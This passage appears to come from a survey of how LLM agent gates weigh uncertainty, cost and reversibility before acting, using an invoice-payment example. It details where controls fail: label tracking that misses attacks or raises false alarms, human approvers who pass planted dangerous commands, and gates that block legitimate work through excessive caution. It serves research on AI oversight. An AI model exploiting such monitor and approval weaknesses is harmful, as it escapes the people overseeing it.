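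The remaining reply is to track dependencies more finely, so that a result inherits labels only from the inputs it used. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tracks the source of each argument in a tool call and checks it according to the argument's role. On three models, this method stopped every attack and completed 38 to 46 percent of ordinary tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL.

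*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention the model gave each input while writing its output. Attention is the internal mechanism that moves information between parts of the text. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses these measurements to decide which inputs the output drew on. In tests with a small Qwen3-8B agent, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9 percent of the real dependencies. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past a FIDES-style policy.

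But this loses one advantage of labels, which is that conservative joins never miss a direct dependency. Sightline limits its misses only on average, and only if new cases resemble the ones used to set its threshold. The gain may also be smaller than the objection suggests. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs to a model had no effect on its output, so even perfect tracking would have kept most of the labels.

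Existing tracking can also be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. In constructed scenarios from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where no information had passed from source to action. It missed 23 of 40 cases where the information had influenced only which action the agent took, an indirect flow that its guarantee doesn't cover.

### Trust in a source and certainty about a fact

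An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, not whether the data is true. The table shows how this difference affects the payment for four possible sources of the account number. In every case, the amount is trusted and the policy allows the payment if the recipient is trusted too.

| Source of the account number | Label | Correct? | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier record that is still valid | Trusted | Yes | Pay |
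| Supplier record that is out of date | Trusted | No | Pay |
| Genuine invoice with a new account | Untrusted | Yes | Hold |
| Forged invoice | Untrusted | No | Hold |

The second row is the dangerous one because the gate would allow payment to the old account. The supplier record's label hasn't changed in the nine months since someone entered it, although the chance that the record is still valid has fallen to 0.85. In the third row, the unknown sender is right but the gate holds the payment anyway, which delays it but is reasonable until someone checks.

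Confidence scores have the opposite weakness. A scan reader may assign near-certain confidence to every digit on a forged invoice, because a forgery can be legible. The low uncertainty score would then allow a payment that a source label would stop.

Trust labels and probabilities also combine differently. Joining any number of trusted inputs gives a trusted result, whereas each additional doubtful input usually lowers the chance that all of them are right. But if two unconnected strangers gave the same account number, it would be more likely to be right, and the join would still label it untrusted.

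Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread the user's intentions or make an unnecessary tool call even when all its data is trusted. An integrity label would not reveal either mistake.

Source rules can still prevent some factual errors. Zhou and colleagues asked agents to compile lists of references on computer science topics. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references. An ELBA agent, which could write only entries fetched from the bibliographic database DBLP, made no such errors in 925 references. The rule worked because the database was accurate and the likely error was the model making up details. If DBLP had listed a wrong year, the agent would have copied it.

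A developer could add the age of the data to its label. FIDES accepts any labels that have an order and a rule for joining them, so a label could combine "trusted" with "checked this month" or "older than six months". The supplier record would then be labelled trusted but old, and "supplier verified" would inherit "old" from it. A policy could require a fresh lookup before any payment based on old data, which would catch the outdated record without estimating a probability. But the policy would treat a nine-month-old record and a nine-year-old one alike, and someone would have to foresee that age could be a problem. An itemised record could state the particular doubt instead, but only if some step had detected it.

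## Weighing the uncertainty against the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking

A rule that requires a fresh lookup before any payment based on old data treats a $40 payment the same as a $40,000 payment. Decision theorists object that the same doubt should block some actions but not others, because the losses differ. They think a gate should estimate what a mistake would cost on average and compare that with the cost of finding out more.

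### Expected loss and the value of a check

The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities:

expected loss = Σ P(outcome) × loss(outcome)

The invoice payment has a 0.235 chance of losing $40,000, so its expected loss is $9,400. A check is worth making if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. Its value, called the value of information, is:

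value of a check = expected loss of the best action now − average expected loss of the best action once the result is in

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Howard argued that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because that also depends on the consequences.

Suppose the company must pay the invoice today. A new scan costs $1 and a fresh lookup of the supplier record costs $5. Both checks are perfect, and the agent corrects any fault they reveal.

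| Checks before paying | Cost of the checks | Expected loss of paying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
| New scan | $1 | $6,000 | $6,001 |
| Fresh lookup | $5 | $4,000 | $4,005 |
| Both | $6 | $0 | $6 |

The scan alone saves $3,400 and the lookup alone saves $5,400, but using both saves $9,400. The extra $600 comes from the 1.5 percent of cases where both faults are present, because correcting only one of them still leaves the money in the wrong account.

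Now suppose the company files its invoices by account number and supplier. Either fault would put the invoice in the wrong folder, and moving it would take $10 of staff time. The probability of a mistake is still 0.235, but the expected loss is only $2.35. A new scan would reduce that loss by $0.85 but cost $1, and a lookup would reduce it by $1.35 but cost $5, so the agent should file the invoice without checking. With these probabilities, the scan becomes worth doing when a mistake costs about $12, and both checks are worth doing when it costs more than about $33.

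Dong and colleagues tested this reasoning on language models. In one task, an agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's illness, worth 10. The other tasks involved choosing flights and shopping online. The model estimated how likely each possibility was and predicted how the user would answer each question. The agent then asked the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed cost, or acted if no question was worth its cost.

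The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Such a threshold has to be reset for each task, because confidence high enough for naming an animal may be too low for a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but someone still has to set the value of a right answer and the cost of a question.

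### Choosing the check

The agent can't tell from the $9,400 which check to make. It needs the two risks, 0.10 and 0.15, which an itemised record lists separately.

The value of one check can also depend on whether the agent does another. Suppose the agent can hold the invoice and incur a $200 late fee. Paying is then better only if the chance of a fault is below 0.5 percent, so without further checks the agent should hold the invoice. After a new scan, the expected loss from paying would still be $6,000, so the agent would still hold it. The scan therefore has no value by itself, and the lookup doesn't either. Doing both costs $6 and saves the $200 late fee.

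An agent that values each check separately would make neither and pay the late fee. Dong and colleagues' method has this weakness because it looks only one question ahead.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found similar dependencies when they built Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. In each task, an agent receives a request and incomplete records, and has to ask an operator about specific objects to learn the missing facts. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Learning that each ride has a 25-minute limit doesn't change the best plan if the agent otherwise knows only the records, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts.

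A fact can also have large consequences and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so learning the price would not help the agent choose.

The language models that Tang and colleagues tested were poor at telling such facts apart. Four models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the models received all the facts at the start. So the models could mostly solve the planning problem but were poor at choosing what to ask.

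### Asking the user or checking the world

SAGE-Agent (Structured Argument Uncertainty guided Elicitation) chooses its questions by looking at the tool call it is about to make. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, start from the fact that a tool has a fixed set of fields, many of which accept only certain values. The agent lists the possible calls and gives each a probability. The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the most likely call:

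value(q) = average probability of the top call after the answer − probability of the top call now

Suppose a user writes "cancel my subscription" and has two subscriptions, each of which the agent can pause or end permanently. The agent has four possible calls, each with a probability of 0.25. Asking which subscription the user means would leave two calls at 0.5 each, so the question is worth 0.25. Asking next whether to pause or end it would leave one call at 1, so that question is worth 0.5. SAGE-Agent also subtracts a penalty each time it asks about a field it has already asked about. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth too little compared with the probability of the most likely call.

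Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with simulated users in five areas, including travel booking and document editing. On ambiguous requests, using GPT-4o, it got 59.7 percent of tool calls completely right, compared with 55.7 percent for the best alternative. It asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56. It still asked too many questions when the request was already complete, averaging 1.08 when none should have been needed.

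SAGE-Agent's formula treats every wrong call as equally bad. Pausing a subscription that the user wanted to end is easy to fix, but ending one that the user wanted to pause may not be. SAGE-Agent also asks only the user, who may know nothing about the smudged digit or the old record in the invoice example.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. The researchers classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve retail and airline customers. They found that 89.1 percent of the missing information, such as the state of a booking or the rules on refunds, was in the outside world. The user had to supply the other 10.9 percent.

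Their system, PROUR, decides at each step whether to act, ask the user or check the world. A model first proposes several interpretations of what the user wants. For each one, it estimates a probability distribution over the agent's next action. PROUR then splits the total uncertainty about that action into two parts:

H(average distribution) = disagreement between interpretations + average H within each interpretation

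Suppose a customer asks for "a later flight", which could mean later today or tomorrow. If each reading clearly calls for a different booking, there is one bit of entropy from disagreement between the readings and none within either, so the agent should ask the customer. If both readings leave the agent split evenly between the same two actions, there is no disagreement and one bit of entropy within each reading, so the agent should look something up. PROUR checks for disagreement first, because the right thing to look up may depend on what the customer meant.

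Li and colleagues also trained a small model to write the questions. With the small Qwen3-8B as the agent, the results on τ-bench were:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Best earlier method | 23.60% | 23.50 |
| PROUR, checking the world only | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| PROUR, with a prompted model choosing between them | 25.75% | 23.39 |
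| Full PROUR | 28.17% | 21.33 |

The entropy calculation therefore added 2.4 percentage points over prompting a model to choose. Training the question writer mattered more, since the agent completed only 22.51 percent of tasks with the same routing and an untrained question writer of the same size. The benefit carried over to a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which improved from 37.12 to 48.20 percent.

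PROUR measures doubt about what to do next, so once the invoice agent has read "supplier verified", both parts of the uncertainty may be near zero, in which case PROUR would let the agent pay. It also uses the same thresholds for a search and a refund, so it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

### Choosing a response by consequence and reversibility

CASEL (Consequence-Aware Selective Execution Layer), published in October 2026, does weigh that cost. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, give the gate six responses to a proposed action: carry it out, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user, send it for human approval, or decline. The gate picks the response m with the lowest total cost:

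J(m) = γₘ × p × c + λk(m) + μq(m)

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, and c is the harm it would then do, on a scale from 0 to 1. γₘ is the share of errors that the response fails to catch. The last two terms account for computing time and for interrupting people. The choice of response also depends on whether the action is reversible. A sandbox is no use for an action that the agent can't undo or rehearse, and human approval is available only for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

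In the paper's simulation, 42 percent of errors remain after verification and 4 percent remain after human approval. If losing the $40,000 counts as a harm of 1, and λ and μ are 0.02 and 0.015, the expected loss is 0.235 for paying without a check, 0.119 for verifying first and 0.063 for asking for approval, so CASEL would send the payment to a person. On the same scale, the $10 filing mistake has a harm c of 0.00025. The expected loss is almost zero for filing directly and 0.02 for verifying first, so CASEL would file the invoice at once.

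Zhang and colleagues compared CASEL with simpler gates in a simulation of 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. Fifty-eight percent of the actions only read data, 28 percent were reversible and 14 percent were irreversible. All the gates below used the same amount of computing, and the first three had the same available responses as CASEL. A serious failure is a wrong action with a harm of at least 0.45.

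| Gate | Runs with a serious failure | Average harm per run | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks actions by uncertainty | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Ranks actions by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Ranks actions by uncertainty × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.56% | 0% |

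Without any gate, 32.76 percent of runs had a serious failure. The uncertainty gate prevented the most failures, but many of them were harmless. Multiplying uncertainty by consequence reduced harm about as much as CASEL's full formula, so CASEL's main advantage was making about 30 percent fewer requests for approval.

The last row is the paper's evidence that reversibility matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that version had no sandbox or human approval, and the simulation assumes that these catch far more errors than verification does.

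A separate test shows why the gate must account for the source of uncertainty. In 10 percent of actions, Zhang and colleagues added a chance that the user's intention was missing, an error that verification and sandboxes could not catch. Without a signal for this ambiguity, CASEL failed seriously in 18.5 percent of runs. With the signal, it asked the user in those cases, and the rate fell to 8.4 percent. CASEL also has a signal for outdated evidence, which could trigger a fresh lookup of the supplier record, but the simulation did not use that signal.

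When Zhang and colleagues added a fixed risk budget for each run, serious failures rose to 11.82 percent of runs with the same amount of computation. Once a run had used up its budget, the gate applied computationally intensive checks to minor actions.

### Declining to act

An agent can also admit that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks discourage this because they give no more credit for declining than for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, propose a score for tool calls that makes wrong ones costly:

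score = (correct calls − incorrect calls) / all calls

Declining counts as zero. A call with probability p of being correct adds 2p − 1 on average, so the agent should make it only if p is above 0.5. If a wrong call loses L times as much as a right one gains, p must be above L/(L + 1). For the invoice with the $200 late fee, a correct payment gains $200 over holding and a wrong one loses $39,800, so L is 199 and the agent must be more than 99.5 percent sure. Broecker and colleagues set L to 1 and say developers can adjust it.

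Their filter runs the model up to five times on the same request and measures how much the results vary. It can compare the text, the token probabilities and the model's hidden states. A classifier trained on calls with known outcomes then decides whether to let the call through or replace it with "I don't know".

They tested the filter on three small models, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. With all three kinds of measurement, the filter raised a Llama model's score from 0.342 to 0.541 on 10,000 synthetic requests, and from 0.025 to 0.229 on requests that none of the available tools could handle. On simple Java functions, the score rose from −0.100 to −0.010, still slightly worse than declining every time.

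Like other methods based on repeated sampling, the filter misses a mistake that the model makes every time. In one case, the model had to average a list of decimal numbers and called a function for whole numbers in all five attempts.

### What human review costs and how much it catches

When a gate can't resolve an uncertainty, it usually sends the question to a person. The calculation then has to include both the time that person spends and the chance that they will notice a mistake.

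People already supervise many agents loosely. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls had some human involvement, though it considers this an upper limit. The figure was 87 percent on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they may have moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

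Step-by-step approval seems to catch little. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

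The testers were working in an artificial environment and had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block harmless ones.

These figures would change CASEL's decision about the invoice. Its simulation assumes that human approval leaves 4 percent of errors in place, but Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 percent. With 86.4 percent in the formula, the cost of asking for approval rises from 0.063 to 0.257, which is more than the cost of paying without any check, and verifying first becomes the best response. An accountant reviewing a single large payment would probably do much better than a tester clicking through commands, but a developer would need to measure that before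 relying on it.

Frequent questions may also make each review less effective. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. If a reviewer of the invoice refused at the same rates, the review would save about $1,600 of the $9,400 expected loss at the start of a session and $470 later on. Fifty trivial requests before the payment would therefore reduce the expected savings by over $1,100 and take up the reviewer's time. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because they look harder at a whole plan than at a single command, or because they have more reasons to want a plan changed.

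People can also be unreliable sources of facts. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in Ask2Decide. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of replies from an ordinary simulated user. SAGE-Agent and PROUR were tested with simulated users, so their questions might work less well with real users.

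### When the probabilities and losses are guesses

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the numbers. The 0.15 for the supplier record may be a rough estimate, and the loss would be smaller if the bank recovered part of the money.

A rough probability is enough for cheap checks on large payments, as long as the agent can still identify which checks to make. Once the digit is settled, the $5 lookup is worth making if the chance that the record is out of date is above 1 in 8,000, so the estimate of 0.15 could be 1,200 times too high without changing the decision. Even the misleading 0.02 that the payment step reports about itself would give an expected loss of $800, far more than the $6 for both checks.

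The quality of the checks matters more. If each one misses a tenth of the faults it looks for, the expected loss from paying is about $990 after both checks. A call to the supplier that takes $50 of an employee's time would be worthwhile if it removed just over 5 percent of that remaining risk. But if each check misses only 1 fault in 200, the remaining expected loss is about $50, and even a perfect call would only break even. The agent can't tell whether the call is worthwhile without data on how often the first two checks miss faults.

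Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL with wrong inputs by separately halving its estimates of probability, its estimates of harm and the effectiveness of every response. Serious failures rose from 7.02 percent of runs to 16.6, 18.8 and 21.0 percent respectively. CASEL still had fewer serious failures each time than the gate that used only uncertainty, which had rates between 23.4 and 25.9 percent. Rough estimates may therefore be good enough for choosing between gates, but not for predicting how much harm an agent will do.

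A possibility that nobody has listed is harder to deal with. If there is a 1 percent chance of a fraud that neither check would reveal, paying after both checks has an expected loss of $400, but the agent will calculate that loss as zero. Adjusting the 0.10 or the 0.15 would not reveal the missing possibility.

Tang and colleagues value a missing fact without using probabilities. They compare the situation in which the fact holds with the one in which it doesn't, and find the plan whose worse result is as good as possible. The loss that remains, measured against the best plan for each situation, is called the minimax regret:

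regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

If the digit is the only open question, paying the invoice could turn out $39,800 worse than holding it, and holding it could turn out $200 worse than paying. Holding is the safer plan, and its regret is $200. This figure doesn't require an estimate of how often the scanner misreads a digit. But it would also be $200 if the scanner made one mistake in a million, and the agent could then spend far more on checking than the risk justified. A gate that allows an action only if every remaining possibility permits it doesn't need such an estimate either, and it too ignores how unlikely a possibility is.

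## Allowing an action only if every remaining possibility permits it

A gate can work without probabilities by using a program that lists the facts that are still open, checks every combination of ways they could turn out, and allows an action only if it is acceptable in all of them.

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability for each fault and a value for each outcome, and both are often guesses. This rule needs only a list of possibilities and a policy stating which actions are acceptable in each, and people can review both before the agent starts work. Even a large doubt doesn't block an action if it has no bearing on whether the action is acceptable. When the rule blocks an action, the possibilities in which the policy forbids it show what the agent has to find out. The rule also never allows many small gains to outweigh a rare disaster, so it suits payments and other irreversible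 actions.

The invoice has four completions.

| Digit | Supplier record | Chance | File the invoice? | Pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | 76.5% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Right | Out of date | 13.5% | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Wrong | Valid | 8.5% | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Wrong | Out of date | 1.5% | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Filing doesn't depend on either answer, so the agent can file the invoice at once. Payment is acceptable only in the first row, so the gate holds it, and would still hold it if the chances in the third column were different. A new scan that confirms the digit removes the last two rows. A fresh lookup that confirms the record then removes the second row, so the gate allows the payment.

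The rule also avoids a problem with valuing checks one at a time. With the $200 late fee, neither the scan nor the lookup was worth doing by itself. Under this rule, each check counts as progress because it removes completions that block the payment.

### Missing information in access control

Security engineers used a similar rule before there were language-model agents. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, consider a company that lets its staff read confidential files unless they also work for a competitor. A request to read a file lists facts about the user, but some may be missing. If missing facts make it unclear whether a rule applies, the system evaluates the policy both ways and keeps every decision that could result. It grants access only if "allow" is the only possible decision.

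Crampton and Morisset proved that, for suitably restricted rules, leaving facts out of a request can only add to the set of possible decisions, so a user can't gain access by disclosing less. Their strongest result assumes that the source of these facts returns either all the values of an attribute or none. If it returned one employer and omitted another, the system would treat the list as complete.

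XACML 3.0, a standard language for access policies, also adopted sets of possible decisions, though "in a rather ad hoc fashion" according to *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017).

### Keeping disagreement between agents

Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the rule to agents that read the same evidence and may disagree about it. Each agent fills in the same form, in which a field can hold a definite value, "unknown" if the evidence doesn't settle it, or "conflicting" if the evidence supports different values. The gate treats "unknown" and "conflicting" alike, but the labels record why the field is in doubt, which matters for choosing a remedy.

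One designated component merges the forms into a shared record. No other component may write to that record, so an agent can't replace "conflicting" with a definite value of its own. In a test, the system blocked all 72 writes by components that lacked permission, and it blocked none without enforcement.

The gate then takes four steps:

1. Find the fields in record s that are unknown or conflicting.
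2. List the completions C(s) by giving each of these fields every value it could take.
3. Apply the policy π to each completion and collect the results: Act(s) = { π(c) : c in C(s) }.
4. If Act(s) contains exactly one action, authorize it. Otherwise, abstain.

The policy here names one action for each complete record, so the gate checks whether all completions lead to the same action. For the payment, the results would be "pay" and "hold", so the gate would abstain. An unknown digit would range over all ten values, not just 3 and 8. With the two states of the supplier record, that gives 20 completions, and payment is still acceptable in only one of them. Listing every digit ensures that the true one is included, which a short list of candidates might not.

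This gate authorizes an action only if the policy prescribes it in every completion. The gate is therefore sound if the true state is one of the completions, because the policy prescribes the action there too. No sound gate could allow more on the same information, because when the policy prescribes different actions in two completions, either action would be wrong in one of them.

The argument assumes that the policy always gives the same answer for the same record, that the list of possible values for each field is complete, and that nothing can bypass the gate. It also assumes that every definite value in the record is correct, so the argument fails if a false entry is marked as known.

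Shan and colleagues also prove that a merge rule that keeps more disagreement can never authorize more actions. Suppose one rule leaves the completions C₁ and a more cautious rule leaves C₂, which includes all of C₁. Any action the policy prescribes for a completion in C₁ is then also prescribed for one in C₂. If the policy prescribes a single action across C₂, it must prescribe that same action across C₁, which contains at least one completion. The cautious rule therefore authorizes a subset of what the other authorizes. The proof applies to good and bad permissions alike, so caution can reduce coverage as well as prevent mistakes.

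### A test on software vulnerabilities

Shan and colleagues tested several merge rules on vulnerability triage, the task of deciding how urgently to fix a security flaw. Three language models (from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families) read the same advisory and filled in five fields. A written policy then determined the action, such as patching immediately or monitoring the flaw. The correct result was for the gate to abstain in 12 of the 36 cases and reach a decision in the other 24. Most of the cases were synthetic variants of real advisories. The researchers recorded the models' answers once and replayed them, so only the merge rule changed.

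| Merge rule | False authorizations, out of 12 | Coverage of the other 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark any disagreement as "conflicting" | 0 | 0.708 |
| Majority vote on each field | 1 | 0.833 |
| Use one chosen model's answers | 3 | 0.792 |
| Last writer wins (six possible orders) | 2–4 | 0.792–0.917 |
| A definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 0.875 |

The false authorization under majority voting concerned exploit maturity, which is how developed the known ways of exploiting a flaw are. Two models entered "confirmed" and the third entered "unknown". The vote produced "confirmed", and the policy called for an immediate patch. When the merge rule kept the disagreement, the completions led to three different actions and the gate abstained.

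Majority voting and keeping disagreement differed in safety on only that one case, so the test can't show which is safer in general. Majority voting decided three more of the 24 decidable cases. Counting correct abstentions, it handled 30 of the 36 cases correctly, compared with 29 for the more cautious rule.

The other merge rules had clearer problems. Letting a definite value override "unknown" caused six false authorizations, even though the result didn't depend on the order in which the models answered. The summarising step in the invoice example does something similar when it replaces two open questions with "supplier verified". When the last answer to arrive replaced earlier ones, the order of arrival changed the gate's verdict in 11 of the 36 cases.

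The gate doesn't abstain every time the models disagree. They disagreed in 18 cases, but this affected the choice of action in only 13. The gate also can't detect an error that all three models share. The expected answers came from the same policy that the gate applied, so the test doesn't show whether that policy leads to good decisions about real vulnerabilities.

The labels have little effect without the gate. On 48 other synthetic cases, a system that marked fields as unknown but had no gate still answered all 24 questions that it should have left open. With the gate, it left those 24 open and answered all of the other 24.

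The paper's abstract reports another large gain, from 24.2 to 100 percent correct actions, which on that test came from making the policy explicit. The abstract credits the gain to having a program apply the policy instead of a language model, but 24.2 percent was the model's score without the policy. With the full policy, the model also scored 100 percent.

### Two harmless errors that combine

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) addresses records that look complete but may contain small errors. Its gate checks a tool result made up of labels, such as its source, and numbers, such as a risk score. Ordinary record-keeping can attach an old source label to a new result or return an outdated score. The developer declares how many labels could be wrong and how far the numbers could have drifted. The gate allows an action only if it is acceptable for every possible record within those limits.

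In the paper's example, an agent tries to approve a transaction. The record lists a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The policy allows approval for scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screening. The source label may be wrong, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher.

| Error | Source | Score | Limit | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Credit check | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
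| Score only | Credit check | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Source only | Sanctions screening | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | Sanctions screening | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

CAGE checks the two errors together and sends the transaction to a person. A system that checked each error separately would approve it, because each is harmless on its own.

The general proof uses the same structure. Let q be the looser limit, q − Δ the stricter one, ε the largest drift and x the recorded score:

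- The action survives a score error if x ≤ q − ε.
- It survives a source error if x ≤ q − Δ.
- It survives both together only if x ≤ q − Δ − ε.

Any score above q − Δ − ε that meets the first two conditions passes both separate checks but is unsafe if both errors occur. In the example, these are the scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50. The width of this range is the smaller of Δ and ε, here 0.08, so no such scores exist if the two sources have the same limit or the score can't drift.

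A gate that uses an itemised record of open questions has to test combinations of entries. A program could check, one entry at a time, whether the action would still be acceptable if that entry were wrong. This would be enough for the invoice payment, since either fault alone blocks it, but it would miss the danger in the transaction, which arises only when entries are wrong together.

A score can drift to infinitely many values, but for a simple upper limit, CAGE only has to test the worst case. It adds the full drift to the score and checks the result once for each possible set of labels. The exact version of CAGE does this when the policy is a program made up of such limits, and it takes less than a microsecond per decision. If no such program exists, CAGE uses a gate trained on labelled examples. The guarantee then covers the gate's consistency, not whether it learned the right policy.

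### How many decisions CAGE leaves to the agent

Delattre and colleagues report no false permissions within the declared limits in five settings, including card transactions, server monitoring and housing rules. For the exact version, the proof already guarantees this result, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works. How often the method lets the agent act is more informative. On ordinary traffic, the exact version cleared 57 percent of card-transaction decisions and 46 percent of server-monitoring decisions, while the learned versions cleared only 2 to 14 percent.

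The learned versions did not always match the actual policy. On a harder set of card transactions, 8.2 percent of the permissions one learned version gave were unsafe under that policy, although its guarantee about the learned gate still held.

The researchers also compared CAGE with language models on transactions that were acceptable as recorded but would be unacceptable under at least one declared error. A 32-billion-parameter model, judging only the record, approved 92 percent of them. When the prompt described the possible errors and asked for the worst case, the model's approval rate fell to an average of 44 percent, but ranged from 0 to 100 percent across three wordings of the instruction. A larger model did better but still approved up to 61 percent under one wording. These models are small by late-2026 standards, so stronger ones might follow the instruction more reliably.

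CAGE can hold legitimate actions as well as harmful ones. In one test on card transactions, none of the transactions it allowed were fraudulent, compared with 3 to 4 percent of those it held. The rest of the held transactions were legitimate, and a person would have to review them or let them wait.

It isn't clear how often two such errors combine in practice. Between 3.5 and 12 percent of cases in the main settings fell into the range where separate checks fail, but the researchers wrote most of the policies themselves. Real rules can have the necessary structure, as with French income ceilings for one kind of social housing, which differ between zones by €5,029 to €34,543. But a zone describes the housing application, not the tool that supplied the data. The researchers checked 31 published agent tools that looked like possible examples and found none with a documented limit that depended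 on the data's source.

### Remote possibilities

The main objection to the rule is that a one-in-a-million possibility can block an action as easily as a likely one. Longer lists of possibilities make this worse. In one CAGE test, adding eight unnecessary label combinations reduced the share of safe decisions the gate allowed from 17.2 to 0.2 percent.

Minority possibilities still matter because one of them may be correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule that member, but if even the most pessimistic member considers an action safe enough, the one who is right must agree.

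Bengio and colleagues propose ignoring theories that the evidence makes implausible, but in their experiment the results depended heavily on the cutoff for implausibility. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in disaster if a reward exceeded a limit. The gate rejected almost every action when it kept many theories, but when it kept few, it rarely rejected anything and disasters were frequent. With a cutoff between these extremes, it performed about as well as a gate that averaged over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

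*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses past cases to determine which possibilities remain. It gives each possibility a score for how badly it fits the evidence, based on factors such as the age and source of a record and whether current tool results agree with it. The developer collects past cases in which the truth is now known and looks up the score that the true possibility received in each. For a target risk α of 5 percent and 2,000 past cases, the cutoff is the 1,901st smallest of these scores. The gate then considers only possibilities that score at or below the cutoff and don't contradict firm evidence.

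If new cases resemble the past ones, the truth is among the remaining possibilities at least 95 percent of the time. The gate allows an action only if all of them permit it, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most 5 percent. This method uses probabilities again, but only to decide which possibilities stay on the list.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that an agent loses nothing by planning for the worst case in such a set if it wants the best result it can guarantee with a given probability, such as 95 percent. The set has to suit the decision, though, and finding the best one requires the full probabilities. Any other set with the same coverage still gives a valid guarantee, though it may be weaker. An agent that instead wants the best average result needs the probabilities themselves. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for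 Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that if a risk-averse agent has only the set, planning for the worst case in it gives the strongest guarantee that holds for all distributions consistent with the set's coverage. Another policy might do better under one particular distribution.

A fixed cutoff can also be too loose. Suppose a fresh lookup has confirmed the supplier record and a better scan reader is 97 percent sure of the digit. With a 5 percent cutoff, the possibility that the digit is wrong could drop off the list, and the gate would allow the payment. The payment would still carry an expected loss of $1,200, which a $1 scan could remove. Akewar and Ranjan warn against using a threshold calibrated on reversible file edits for financial transactions.

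The 5 percent limit also applies to each decision separately. If an agent made 20 independent decisions, each with a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be 64 percent.

Further checks can recover much of what an agent loses by being cautious. Akewar and Ranjan simulated agents whose memories might be outdated, contradictory, planted or based on expired permissions. If no action was acceptable in every remaining possibility, SafeCommit chose the check expected to rule out the most possibilities that blocked action, relative to the resources the check required.

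| Gate | Episodes with an unsafe action | Episodes in which the agent acted | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the most plausible possibility | 41.2% | 100% | 0 |
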